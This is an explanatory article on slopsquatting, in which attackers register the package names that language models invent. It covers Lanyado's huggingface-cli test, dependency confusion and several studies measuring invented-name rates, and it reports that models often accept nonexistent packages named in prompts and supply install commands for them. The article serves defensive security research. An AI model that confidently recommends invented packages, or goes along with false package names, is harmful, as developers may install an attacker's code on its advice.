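# Attacks that register the software packages and other names AI models invent

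## What is a hallucinated package, and how can it be used against a developer?

A hallucinated package is a software package that a language model recommends even though it doesn't exist. The model may include the package's name in the code it writes or in the install command it gives the user. The mistake does little harm by itself, because the command fails and the user looks for something else. However, public package registries let almost anyone claim an unused name. Someone who learns which names models tend to invent can register one, publish their own code under it, and wait for people to install it on a model's advice. This practice has been called slopsquatting since April 2025.

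The best-known demonstration involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Users who asked a language model how to install the company's command-line tool could get the answer `pip install huggingface-cli`. No package had that name until the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered one to see whether people would install it.

### Packages, registries and install commands

A package is a bundle of reusable code. Developers rely on packages because other people have already written most of what an ordinary program needs, such as code for reading image files. A registry is a public service that stores packages and distributes them by name. Python's main registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript's is npm. To get a package, the developer types a one-line command such as `pip install numpy`. The installer, here pip, looks up that name in the registry, then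 downloads the package and any others it depends on.

Developers usually supply only a package's name when they install it, so what they get depends on who holds that name. Each name on a registry belongs to a single project, and PyPI gives it to whoever registers it first. Under PyPI's *name retention* document, a developer who runs a project elsewhere cannot claim its name from a stranger's active project on PyPI, even if the developer's project is well known and the stranger's is not.

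No reviewer has to approve a package before it is published. PyPI depends heavily on security researchers to find malicious packages after publication, and in *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) it announced a button for reporting them.

Installing a package can immediately run its author's code. By default, pip "involves running arbitrary code from distributions", according to pip's *Secure installs* page. The installer unpacks a pre-built Python package (a "wheel") without running its code, but a source package can run code while the installer builds it. Veracode notes in *Python Package Installation Attacks* that one source package anywhere among the dependencies is enough for this to happen.

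npm also used to run packages' install scripts automatically. In version 12 those scripts run only if the developer has allowed them, as GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This is a real improvement. By the security firm Socket's account, almost every worm and credential stealer that hit npm since late 2025 ran at install time. But people install packages in order to use them, and a package's code also runs when a program loads it, typically with access to whatever files and passwords the program can reach. An attacker who loses the install script has to wait until somebody starts the program.

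### Where the wrong names come from

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, and it does not check a package registry unless it has a search tool and uses it. Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package-data service Ecosyste.ms, notes that the package name it predicts is sometimes real and sometimes not. The user cannot tell which from the name alone, because real package names follow loose conventions (a product, a hyphen, a word for what the package does) and invented names can follow them too.

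The wrong name in the Hugging Face case was a reasonable guess, because users ran the company's command-line tool by typing `huggingface-cli`. The tool came inside a package called `huggingface_hub`, so the correct instruction was to install that package, at that time with an optional extra for the command line. The tool is now called `hf`, and Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* guide gives `pip install -U "huggingface_hub"` as the pip command for installing it.

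The wrong name was also a valid one in Homebrew, a separate package manager for macOS and Linux, whose *brew install huggingface-cli* page offered the tool under that name in June 2025. Whether a package exists therefore depends on the registry. People also get these names wrong; when Simon Willison (2024) wrote about Lanyado's test on his blog and corrected the models' command, he got the correct package's name slightly wrong.

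Python can also cause confusion because a package has two names: the install name, which goes to the registry, and the import name, which appears in the code. The two are identical for numpy but differ for OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library whose instructions are to install `opencv-python` and then write `import cv2`. A user who mistook the import name for the install name asked on a Python forum, *I can't install cv2 with pip. Why?*, and was told to install `opencv-python`.

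Often the mismatch is a matter of history. Pillow, an image library, began as a fork of an older one called PIL and kept `PIL` as its import name so that existing users could switch with little effort. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*, matching names are only a convention, which PyPI does not enforce. The guide's maintainers warn developers against blindly installing a package because some code imports that name, since the result may be an unintended or even malicious package. (PyPI does mostly ignore the difference between hyphens and underscores, so that part of a name is hard to get wrong.)

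When a package's import name differs from its install name, a model can write a correct line of code and then a wrong install command. The training text repeats the import name many times but may give the install name only once, at the top of a tutorial.

Lanyado (2023), in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, suggested two other ways a model may come to recommend a package that doesn't exist. It may take the name of a project on GitHub, the code-hosting site, that nobody ever published as a package. Or it may name a package that existed when the training data was collected but has since disappeared.

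### From a wrong name to a stranger's code

Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, called the attack "AI package hallucination". An attacker asks a model programming questions, looks for recommended packages that do not exist in the registry, and publishes a package under one of those names. When someone else asks a similar question, receives the same name and installs the package, the attacker's code can run on that person's machine.

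Registering the invented name also removes the victim's only automatic warning, which is the error message the install command gives when a package doesn't exist. After registration, the same command succeeds and the model's answer looks correct.

For his 2023 post, Lanyado acted out the whole attack with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. As the attacker, he got the name of an unpublished npm package from ChatGPT and published a harmless package under it. The package reported the name of any machine that ran it. As the victim, he asked the same question again, got the same name, and installed the package. The test showed that the steps work in sequence, but not that a real developer would install the package, because one team played both roles.

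The attack works only if the model repeats the invented name to someone other than the attacker and an outsider can claim that name. Lanyado's larger follow-up, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, put "how to" questions about five programming languages to four models and found many invented names for Go and .NET that were useless to an attacker. Go has no central registry. A package's name is an address, and many of the invented addresses pointed to domains or user accounts that already had owners. The .NET registry reserves certain prefixes, such as Microsoft's and Google's, but PyPI had no such protection for huggingface-cli.

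For the attack to work, the developer also has to trust the model's answer. People stop checking the package names a model gives because most of them are real. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) compares the developer to a driver whose navigation system has been right on many commutes home and one evening leads to the wrong place.

### The huggingface-cli test

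Lanyado found the name huggingface-cli while collecting answers for the follow-up, which he published in March 2024. He uploaded an empty package under that name, in January 2024 according to Willison. The package had very little to attract anyone. An April 2024 copy of its PyPI page, *HuggingFace integration*, shows version 0.1, a 745-byte source file and no project description.

In three months the package received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. He also searched GitHub for the name and reported that several large companies used or recommended the package in their repositories. For example, the README file (introductory page) of a research repository from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, included instructions for installing it. Anyone who followed those instructions would have downloaded Lanyado's package, even without asking an AI model.

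The 30,000 downloads cannot be read as a count of deceived developers. PyPI does not display download counts on its project pages, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Many organisations keep mirrors, which are full copies of the registry that download every new package automatically. PyPI Stats' *FAQs* page warns that mirrors probably inflate the counts of less common packages in particular. Security scanners also fetch new packages. However, pip keeps local copies of what it has already downloaded, which lowers the count.

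Lanyado knew about the scanners and, as a sensible control, uploaded a second dummy package with a nonsense name to see how many downloads a package gets when nobody wants it. Chris Barker (2017), in *Outstanding questions for PEP 541*, had proposed much the same thing on a Python mailing list, as a baseline for packages that are "downloaded but not used". Lanyado did not publish the second package's download count, so readers cannot subtract it from the first's. A nonsense name may also give too low a baseline if scanners download new packages more often when their names include a famous company's name.

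Downloads of another small package give some idea of the background traffic. *PyPI in the face*, a 2025 talk by lesteve, breaks down the downloads of skore, a data-science tool, by the program that made them. In March 2025, the two ordinary installers, pip and uv, accounted for 642 of about 2,200 downloads. The other nearly 1,600 came from mirrors, scripts, browsers and unidentified sources. The largest single source was bandersnatch, a program for running mirrors, with 771. Lanyado's package averaged about 10,000 downloads a month. The comparison is rough because the packages and years differ, but it suggests that background traffic explains only a modest part of his total.

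Even so, the number of remaining downloads doesn't show how many people installed the package. Automated build systems often reinstall a project's packages every time someone changes the code, and PyPI Stats can't easily separate those downloads from the rest. A single project that lists huggingface-cli as a requirement could have produced hundreds of downloads.

The count also doesn't show where users got the name. Some probably got it from a model. Others could have copied it from a README like Alibaba's, or assumed, as the models did, that a command named `huggingface-cli` comes in a package named huggingface-cli. The test is good evidence that many real installations would have downloaded code from whoever held the name, but much weaker evidence of how many of those installations a model caused.

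### Slopsquatting, typosquatting and dependency confusion

The attack had no catchy name for almost two years. By Nesbitt's account, the term "slopsquatting" came out of a conversation he had in April 2025 with Seth Larson, a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing registries' logs of failed requests, which record the non-existent packages that people have tried to install and would show an attacker which invented names are worth registering. When Nesbitt said the practice needed a good name, Larson suggested combining "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting". Nesbitt posted the term on the social network Mastodon, and it caught on quickly. Sarah Gooding (2025) explained it in an article for Socket on 8 April, and four days later Willison (2025) quoted Nesbitt's post, which describes slopsquatting as "the AI brother of typosquatting".

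Typosquatting means registering a misspelling of a real package name to catch people who mistype it. It relies on imitating a popular package, so defenders can treat a new name one letter away from a famous one as suspicious. Lanyado argued in 2023 that familiar techniques like this were already detectable, and that invented names would let attackers do without them. An invented name doesn't have to resemble a real one. Typing more carefully doesn't protect against slopsquatting either, because the victim types the name exactly as the model gave it.

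Dependency confusion exploits the installer's settings. Many companies keep internal packages on a private registry, and their installers may check both that registry and the public one. If a company has an internal package at version 1.2.0, an attacker can publish a package with the same name on the public registry and number it 99.0.0. Depending on the configuration, the installer may fetch the attacker's version because its number is higher. The security researcher Alex Birsan made the technique public in February 2021, after using it to get into more than 35 large companies, including Apple and Microsoft. Nesbitt writes that Birsan earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw.

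In that attack, the name is real and the developer has asked for the right package. The attacker's main difficulty is learning what a company calls its internal packages, which Birsan did by searching leaked files and error messages, one target at a time. Slopsquatting requires no knowledge of any particular company, but the attacker cannot choose the victims.

Nesbitt worries that the two could combine. Training data includes code that companies exposed by accident, so a name that looks invented to an outsider may belong to a company's real internal package. An attacker who registered that name publicly could reach the company's developers without having targeted them. Nesbitt called the idea speculative and had seen no documented case when he wrote.

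## How are invented package names counted?

The best-known statistic about package hallucination is that 19.7% of the packages AI models recommended were missing from the registries. It comes from the first large study of the problem, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Those models are now several generations old, so the figure is out of date. The method still matters because later researchers have reused the study's prompts and compared their results with its rates.

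### The first large study

Spracklen and colleagues began in February 2024 with the models that then ranked highest for writing code. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were commercial. The other 13 were freely downloadable open models, such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral, which the researchers ran in a compressed form, as a user with ordinary hardware would. Fourteen models wrote both Python and JavaScript, and two Python specialists wrote only Python. This made 30 tests of about 19,200 prompts each, which produced 576,000 code samples.

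About half of the prompts were questions programmers had asked on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The researchers picked 240 topics and took the most upvoted questions on each. For the other half, they took the descriptions of popular packages on PyPI and npm and had another model, Llama-2 70B, turn each into a programming task.

The researchers next identified the packages each answer called for in three ways. They searched the answers for install commands, which the models had included unprompted in about 7% of outputs. They gave each code sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code needed. They also showed the model the original question again and asked which packages would help with it. A user whose code fails because a package is missing might ask similar questions. The researchers didn't rely on the import lines in the code because an import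 name can differ from the package's install name. They compared every name with a list of all the packages on PyPI or npm as of 10 January 2024, and counted a name as invented if it wasn't on the list.

The models generated 2.23 million package names in total, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were not on the lists. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% for Python, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 35.7% for JavaScript.

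The overall figure depends heavily on which models the researchers included, because it pools the names from every model, and open models supplied about 83% of the names. With equal numbers of commercial and open models, the figure would have been much lower, even if each model had behaved the same way.

### One in five of what?

People often misquote the result. The developer Bobby Blaine writes in *Slopsquatting* that one in five AI-generated code samples recommends a package that doesn't exist. Gooding gave the 19.7% correctly in her article for Socket, but wrote that the two worst models hallucinated "in over a third of outputs". The figures above a third are shares of package names, not of outputs, and are for JavaScript only.

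Two different rates are easy to confuse here:

Mention-level rate = invented package mentions ÷ all package mentions

Generation-level rate = answers that contain at least one invented package ÷ all answers

Spracklen and colleagues reported only the mention-level rate. The generation-level rate could be higher or lower, depending on how many packages each answer names and whether the invented ones cluster in a few answers. It can't exceed the number of invented mentions divided by the number of answers. For the 2024 study that limit is 440,445 ÷ 576,000, or 76%, so we can infer very little from the totals about how many samples were affected. Only about 3% of the names in the study came from install commands. The models gave the rest in reply to the follow-up questions, so a sample could count towards the total even if its own text contained no invented name.

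With newer models, the share of package mentions that are invented can instead be higher than the share of answers that contain an invented package. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, mentioned invented packages 982 times, which was 5.02% of all its package mentions. Some answers contained more than one of these mentions, so they appeared in about 860 of its 39,969 answers, or 2.15%.

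The two rates differ partly because GPT-5.4-mini declined, or returned no usable code, for 31.51% of the prompts. These answers contain no packages, so they don't affect the mention-level rate, but they count as answers and so lower the generation-level rate, which would be about 3.1% without them. The rest of the gap arises because the model named only about 0.7 packages per answer on average even when it did answer. The choice of rate also changes the ranking, since GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention-level rate of the five models but the lowest generation-level rate.

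Differences in what the early studies counted probably explain much of an apparent disagreement between them. Spracklen and colleagues noted that Lanyado's rates were four to six times higher than theirs for the same models, for example 24.2% against 5.76% for GPT-3.5. But Lanyado was counting questions. By his later description, GPT-3.5 recommended at least one invented package for almost 30% of the 457 questions in his 2023 test. The market research firm IDC also describes the results of his 2024 follow-up as shares of prompts.

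The Spracklen and Lanyado studies may disagree much less than their raw percentages suggest. In the Spracklen study, GPT-3.5 gave about four package names per Python prompt. If each name has a 5.76% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the four is wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.0576)⁴, or about 21%, which is close to Lanyado's 24.2%. The comparison is rough, because wrong names probably cluster, which would lower the 21%, and the two studies used different questions.

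Long answers can distort a rate too. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) calculated both the mention-level rate, which pools mentions from all prompts, and the average invented share per prompt. For Qwen-1.5b, a small open model, the mention-level rate for the programming language Rust was 63.1%, while the per-prompt average was 39.8%. The mention-level rate was higher because the model made more mistakes when it listed many packages, and pooling gives those long lists more weight.

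The generation-level rate is more useful for estimating how often users come across an invented package, as long as the researchers also report refusals. Comparisons with 2024 should use the mention-level rate, because it is the only one Spracklen and colleagues published.

### Errors that make the rate too high

Python comes with a standard library of modules, such as `os`, `math` and `json`, that need no installation. PyPI doesn't list them as packages. A researcher who checks names only against PyPI will therefore count a valid recommendation to use `json` as an invention.

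Djire and colleagues measured this error on eight small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters). They asked the models to recommend packages for 1,000 Python tasks and scored the lists twice, once counting standard-library modules as invented and once accepting them as real. With ordinary settings, accepting them lowered the invented share from 32.3% to 24.7%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was largest, at 9.4 points, when the models criticised and revised their own lists. For Ruby, the difference never exceeded 2.5 points.

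Djire and colleagues measured overstatements of up to 9.4 points in the Python rates from their own runs, and conclude that previous work overstated its rates by as much. Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because they didn't recount anyone else's results. An overstatement of 9.4 points was impossible for GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 study, where its entire Python rate was 3.59%.

The 2024 study probably contains some error of this kind, though. Spracklen and colleagues don't describe removing standard-library modules. Their follow-up instructions also told the model to begin its reply with a package name, even if the code needed nothing from a registry, so the model might well have named a standard-library module such as `json`. Outsiders can't easily check, because the team shares its list of invented names only with verified researchers, to keep it from attackers. Churilov, who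 took names from the answers themselves, looked for standard-library modules among his candidates and found none. The size of the error seems to depend mostly on how researchers get the names from the model.

His approach has a different weakness because it takes names from import lines. Some packages, such as OpenCV and Pillow, have an import name that differs from their registry name. A researcher who looks up the import name in the registry may find nothing and count it as invented, although the model's code is correct. The import name is an error only if the model puts it in an install command.

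Registry lists also go out of date as new packages appear on PyPI and npm. A package published after the researchers saved their list looks invented, even if it was available when the model recommended it. Programs that extract names from answers also make mistakes, such as picking up a fragment of a file path or a name with a line break in it. Registries would reject some of these strings as names, so an attacker couldn't register them.

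Other names are correctly counted as invented even though a real package has, or once had, the same name. Of the 76,489 distinct names that models invented for Python in the 2024 study, 8.7% matched real JavaScript packages, which don't help someone installing from PyPI. Spracklen and colleagues also looked for packages that had existed on PyPI and later disappeared, which Lanyado had suggested as one explanation for invented names. They found only 133, about 0.17% of the names.

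### Errors that make the rate too low

A researcher can only count the names that the extraction program finds. Churilov's program read `pip install` commands, but only the first package in each. It read `npm install` commands only inside code blocks. It skipped requirements files, which list a project's packages, and the commands of other installers such as uv, Poetry and Yarn. Reading more formats could raise the generation-level rate but not lower it, because each additional name in an answer might be invented. The mention-level rate would rise only if models invent names more often in the unread formats than in those the program already reads.

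The models Churilov tested in April 2026 may also have seen the prompts in training, because Spracklen and colleagues made them public in January 2025. He didn't try a new set. All 16 models in the 2024 study invented more Python names for questions and packages that had become popular in the previous year than for older ones, which is some evidence that models invent fewer names when the material is familiar.

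The type of prompt also makes a large difference. In 2024, CodeLlama 34B invented 15.2% of the Python packages it named for tasks written by Llama-2, but 28.6% for Stack Overflow questions. In Python, 15 of the 16 models invented a larger share of names on the Stack Overflow questions. Churilov found the reverse for all five of his models, so it's hard to say which set of prompts gives the more realistic rate.

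Once somebody registers an invented name, the registry lists it as a package, and a simple check counts it as real. The check therefore misses the names that attackers have already taken, which are the ones that matter most to users. Spracklen and colleagues called their results a lower bound for this reason.

A partial solution is to compare dates. Churilov looked up when each package first appeared and still counted a name as invented if somebody had registered it after the model gave it. This kept 25 names in the count. Comparing dates can't identify a name that an attacker registered before the test. For example, his models suggested 13 npm packages that had once carried malware and that npm had since replaced with placeholders. They didn't count as inventions because they existed before the test. garak, a tool for testing language models, looks for packages with "short or no history"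 in the registry and has an optional cutoff date, so users can treat recently registered packages as suspect. For Ruby, it also checks names against the standard library.

Placeholders can also pass as existing packages. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), a study of Go packages, describes one name that passed its check for existing packages. When the researchers inspected the name, they found it was template text that the user was supposed to replace with a real name.

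### How much a recount changed

Churilov's study is unusually informative about these errors because he corrected it himself. In the first three versions, he checked names against the 2025 package lists supplied with the Spracklen data. For the fourth, in November 2026, he kept the same answers but checked the names against the live registries. He wrote down the rules before starting, although only his own records confirm the date.

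He looked up each name in two ways and repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. He counted a name as absent only if both methods failed to find it both times. If the methods disagreed, he classed the name as unknown and left it out. He also removed malformed names and the import names of real packages, using a table that matches about 1,157 common import names to their packages.

The total fell from 7,955 invented mentions to 6,363, a drop of 20%. The rates for the five models had ranged from 4.62% to 6.10%, and they now ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%. Adding up his corrections for the five models gives the following breakdown:

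| Reason for removal | Mentions removed |
|---|---:|
| Import name of a real package | 906 |
| Malformed name | 305 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 299 |
| Existence or date uncertain | 75 |
| Other | 7 |
| Total | 1,592 |

Import names explain 906 of the removals, more than half, and those 906 involve only 54 distinct names. Using live registries mattered much less, since outdated lists explain only 299 removals, less than a fifth. A fairly short table of common packages can therefore remove a lot of false alarms, but rarer import names that are missing from the table still count as inventions in the corrected figures.

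The errors were also spread unevenly across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 169 of the 305 malformed names, and its count of invented mentions fell by 25% after correction, compared with about 17% for GPT-5.4-mini. An uncorrected count can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as the overall figures. The number of names that all five models invented also fell, from 127 to 104. Churilov found that the 127 was wrong even by his old method, which gave 139 when applied to his stored data.

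Even after these corrections, his rates aren't fully comparable with those from 2024, because he took names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues got nearly all of theirs from follow-up questions. Their tables list install commands separately, which allows a rough check. For the three GPT models, 5.5% of the packages in install commands didn't exist, close to the 5.1% for all the packages they named. The gap was much larger for the 13 open models, at 14% in install commands and 23% overall. Comparing a 2026 open model's rate with the 21.7% from 2024 would therefore exaggerate how much open models have improved.

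## How often do current models invent package names?

On ordinary prompts, the newest models that researchers have tested invent between 3.6% and 5% of the packages they mention. Small models that run on a developer's own machine invent a larger share. When a request already contains an invented name, most open models accept it.

### Five models on the 2024 prompts

The best recent evidence on ordinary use comes from Churilov's corrected figures. In April 2026 he tested five models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese company's model and the only one of the five whose weights anyone can download. The models gave 199,840 answers to the prompts from the 2024 study, half of which asked for Python and half for JavaScript.

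Depending on the model, 2.15% to 3.39% of the answers contained at least one invented package. The table gives this rate and the mention-level rate by language, in percent.

| Model | Python, mentions | JavaScript, mentions | All mentions | Python, answers | JavaScript, answers | All answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 4.15 | 0.69 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 | 5.11 | 0.60 | 2.75 |
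| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 | 5.88 | 1.11 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 | 4.68 | 0.81 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 2.15 |

Depending on the model, between one in 17 and one in 26 answers to requests for Python code included an invented package. For JavaScript, the highest rate was one in 90. The gap between the languages is wider per answer than per package mention, partly because the models named fewer packages in JavaScript. The overall rates imply that about 70% of all package mentions came from the Python half of the answers.

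The differences between models are small. The mention-level rates for Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are too close to rank. Haiku invents names less often than Sonnet, and the difference is statistically significant. This is odd because Haiku is the smaller model, and in 2024 the smaller models in a family tended to invent more. Churilov at first credited Haiku's extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. He later found that his program had never switched it on, and he now offers no explanation.

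The type of prompt mattered more than the model. GPT-5.4-mini invented 1.52% of the packages it named for Stack Overflow's most popular questions of all time, the lowest rate of the five models. For tasks that a language model had written from the descriptions of recently popular packages, it invented 6.28%, the highest rate. Across all five models, the rates were 2.28% for all-time popular Stack Overflow questions and 3.10% for recent ones, compared with 4.79% and 5.44% for the corresponding machine-written tasks.

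Churilov guesses that machine-written tasks stray from what the models saw in training. Another possibility is that each of these tasks describes what one package does, so a model that doesn't remember the package may make up a name that fits the description. He also argues that rates measured on Stack Overflow questions are lower bounds for real use, but this doesn't follow, because only those questions came from real developers.

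"Recent" here means popular in the year before the 2024 study. By April 2026 that material was more than two years old, and the models had probably had time to learn it. All five still invented more names for it than for the all-time favourites, so a topic's age can't fully explain the difference. People may also have written less about the recent topics.

### What changed since 2024

Haiku, the best of the five newer models, had a rate of 3.63%, almost the same as the 3.59% of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study. The 2024 figure covers only Python, where Haiku's rate was 4.38%, so Haiku may be slightly worse. All five newer models are below 5.2%, the 2024 average for commercial models, though some only narrowly.

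This may understate the progress, because Churilov didn't test the strongest models of the time. *3DCodeEdit* (2026), a benchmark for editing 3D programs, dates Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to February 2026, two months before his test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably released before October 2025, the earliest release date he gives, since *3DCodeEdit* dates the related Gemini 2.5 Flash to June 2025. He also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, and he ran both Anthropic models without extended thinking.

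The change among open models looks much larger. In 2024, on average, 21.7% of the packages they named were invented, while the figure for DeepSeek V3.2 is 4.80%, which is within the range of the commercial models. But results from one model aren't enough to conclude that open models in general have caught up. DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, whereas the CodeLlama models in the 2024 study had between 7 and 34 billion. The two studies also took names from different parts of the answers, which exaggerates the drop. The model tested may not even have been V3.2, because DeepSeek's service returned the name of a later model, V4 Flash, around the time of the test.

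Spracklen and colleagues found more invented package names in JavaScript than in Python, but Churilov found the reverse in all five models he tested. The share of package mentions that were invented was 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points higher in Python, and the gap remained after he excluded the import names of real packages.

The reversal may be due more to how researchers count than to newer models. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models of the 2024 generation and already found invented packages in an average of 23% of Python answers and 15% of JavaScript answers. Like Churilov, they took names from the import lines in the code, while Spracklen and colleagues relied mostly on follow-up questions. Krishna and colleagues don't describe any correction for import names that differ from install names, so their Python figure is probably too high.

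Churilov suggests several causes for these changes and tests none of them. Python package names may be harder to guess because they mix single words, underscores, dots and hyphens, and often differ from the import name, whereas npm's names follow a flatter convention. The five models may be so close together because AI companies have got nearly all they can from cleaning up package references in the training data. The companies may also have converged on similar methods for the last stages of training. His evidence for the data-cleaning explanation is that the best rates of 2024 and 2026 match almost exactly, which could be a coincidence.

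Krishna and colleagues propose a simpler reason for JavaScript's low rate, which is that npm has so many packages that a guessed name is more likely to match one. In July 2026 npm had about 4.2 million names, compared with 857,000 on PyPI. If this explanation is right, the low rate is only partly reassuring, because a wrong guess that matches a stranger's package installs without an error message.

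### Small models on a developer's own machine

Many developers run small open models locally, because it is cheap or because they don't want to send their code to an outside company. Djire and colleagues tested eight such models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages the models recommended did not exist. The rates ranged from 12.1% for Gemma-4b to 35.6% for DeepSeek-1.3b. Qwen-1.5b supplied 42% of the invented Python names because it wrote long lists and made many mistakes. If each model counts equally, the average rate is about 22%.

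Within each family, larger models invented a smaller share of the package names they gave. Across the four programming languages in the study, Google's Gemma invented 38.2% of its package names at 1 billion parameters and 18.4% at 4 billion. The DeepSeek and Qwen families improved by similar amounts.

The fivefold gap between these small models and the models in Churilov's study, which invented about 5% of their Python packages, is not a reliable measure of how much worse small models are. Djire and colleagues asked for a list of useful packages and no code. A model that has to produce a list may keep adding names after it runs out of packages it knows, and Qwen-1.5b gave about eight per task. Some of the models are also old, such as the DeepSeek-Coder family, which dates from 2023.

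Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, shows how much the set-up matters, because three teams tested it on Python and got very different results:

| Study | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Krishna and colleagues | Answers with at least one invented package | 5.5% |
| Djire and colleagues | Invented share of the packages in its lists | 24.5% |
| *Names Can Hurt* | Prompts on which a detector still objected after a retry | 28.7% |

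The lowest figure comes from only 13 coding tasks, which Krishna and colleagues worded in seven ways and repeated five times. A single task can therefore change the result a lot, which may be why the much larger Llama 3.1 70B had a much higher rate in the same test, 25.9%.

The highest figure can include real packages flagged as suspicious, so it isn't a rate of invented names. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a system that checks whether each package in the code a model writes is on PyPI, then uses a classifier to look for signs that an existing package is suspicious. If either check fails, the model gets one more try. The second attempt also failed on 86 of 300 handwritten prompts. The failure rate was zero on 20 data-engineering tasks and 73.3% on the hardest group of prompts, which Raj and Sahu had written to tempt the model into inventing something.

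Half of the packages that Raj and Sahu's system flagged exist on PyPI. They describe these as squatted names or poor-quality lookalikes, but 36 of the roughly 90 flags were for `pil`. `PIL` is the correct import name of Pillow, so at least some of that code was probably fine. Only about 11% of the 823 packages they checked were missing from PyPI. Even that figure includes answers to many prompts designed to cause errors, and some of the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, which took over when the smaller model failed.

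A developer can expect a small local model to invent more package names than a large one. The difference is hard to estimate because nobody has given both the same prompts and counted the invented names in the same way.

### Rust

Rust is a programming language for software where speed and security matter. Its packages are called crates, and its registry is crates.io. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave 2,794 Rust tasks to six models and looked up 48,494 crate references from the resulting code. They classed 22.23% of them as invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, at 26.90%.

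One result suggests that the count measures something other than a model's memory for crate names. Model size made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 20.4% with half a billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion, and both versions did better than Claude 4 Opus, one of the leading commercial models of 2025. The smaller Qwen model is unlikely to know Rust's crates better than Claude 4 Opus does.

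About 45% of the "invented crates" are real Rust modules, mostly from the standard library. Zheng and colleagues treat these as cases where the model mistook a module for a crate. But a Rust programmer can import a standard module with one line and then use its short name, followed by a double colon. The extraction program extracts names from that position, so it seems likely to count some correct code as an error. Five of the ten most frequent names on their list are standard Rust terms with a stray "t" in front, which looks like a misread tab character.

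Leaving out the modules would lower the overall rate to about 12%, and some extraction errors would remain. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a crate reference in the code also doesn't install anything. Cargo, Rust's installer, downloads only the crates that a separate project file declares. Comparing the Zheng paper's 22% with Churilov's 3.6% to 5% therefore doesn't show that Rust is four or five times more dangerous.

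Other studies give better evidence that models are more likely to invent package names for Rust. All eight small models in the study by Djire and colleagues invented a larger share of packages for Rust than for Python. DeepSeek-6.7b invented 44.8% of its Rust packages and 12.6% of its Python packages. In tests by Krishna and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o named an invented package in 11.0% of its Rust answers and 3.5% of its Python answers.

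Two explanations seem plausible. One is that models have less Rust to learn from. The Stack, a large public collection of code, contains about 40 gigabytes of Rust, compared with 190 of Python and 480 of JavaScript. The other is that Rust's registry, crates.io, is small. It had about 170,000 names in January 2025, so a guess was less likely to match a real package there than on PyPI or npm.

### Prompts that already contain a false name

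So far the false names have come mostly from the models, but a user can also ask for a package that doesn't exist, perhaps because a colleague or another model mentioned it. Krishna and colleagues call it "induced" hallucination when a model uses a false name it was given, and "natural" hallucination when the model invents one. Induced hallucination was nearly twice as common in their tests, though they ran few induced prompts.

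Later tests found a much larger difference. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on 270 programming requests written to be impossible to fulfil. Some requests asked for mathematically impossible algorithms, and others named packages that had never been published. A good answer to the second kind would say that the package doesn't exist and perhaps suggest a real one. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human's on 94% of a sample of 138.

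In one request, a user on a deadline wants to load settings from a file using a specific npm package that doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models went along with the request. DeepSeek V3.2 gave an install command, a list of options and a security tip for the package.

The models accepted nonexistent npm packages in 94% of cases, Rust crates in 87%, and Python packages in 63%. They accepted misspellings of real names only 14% of the time. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with requests that look ordinary. Across all 270 requests, the models failed more often when asked for an example for internal documentation (64%) than when the user said they were learning the language (43%).

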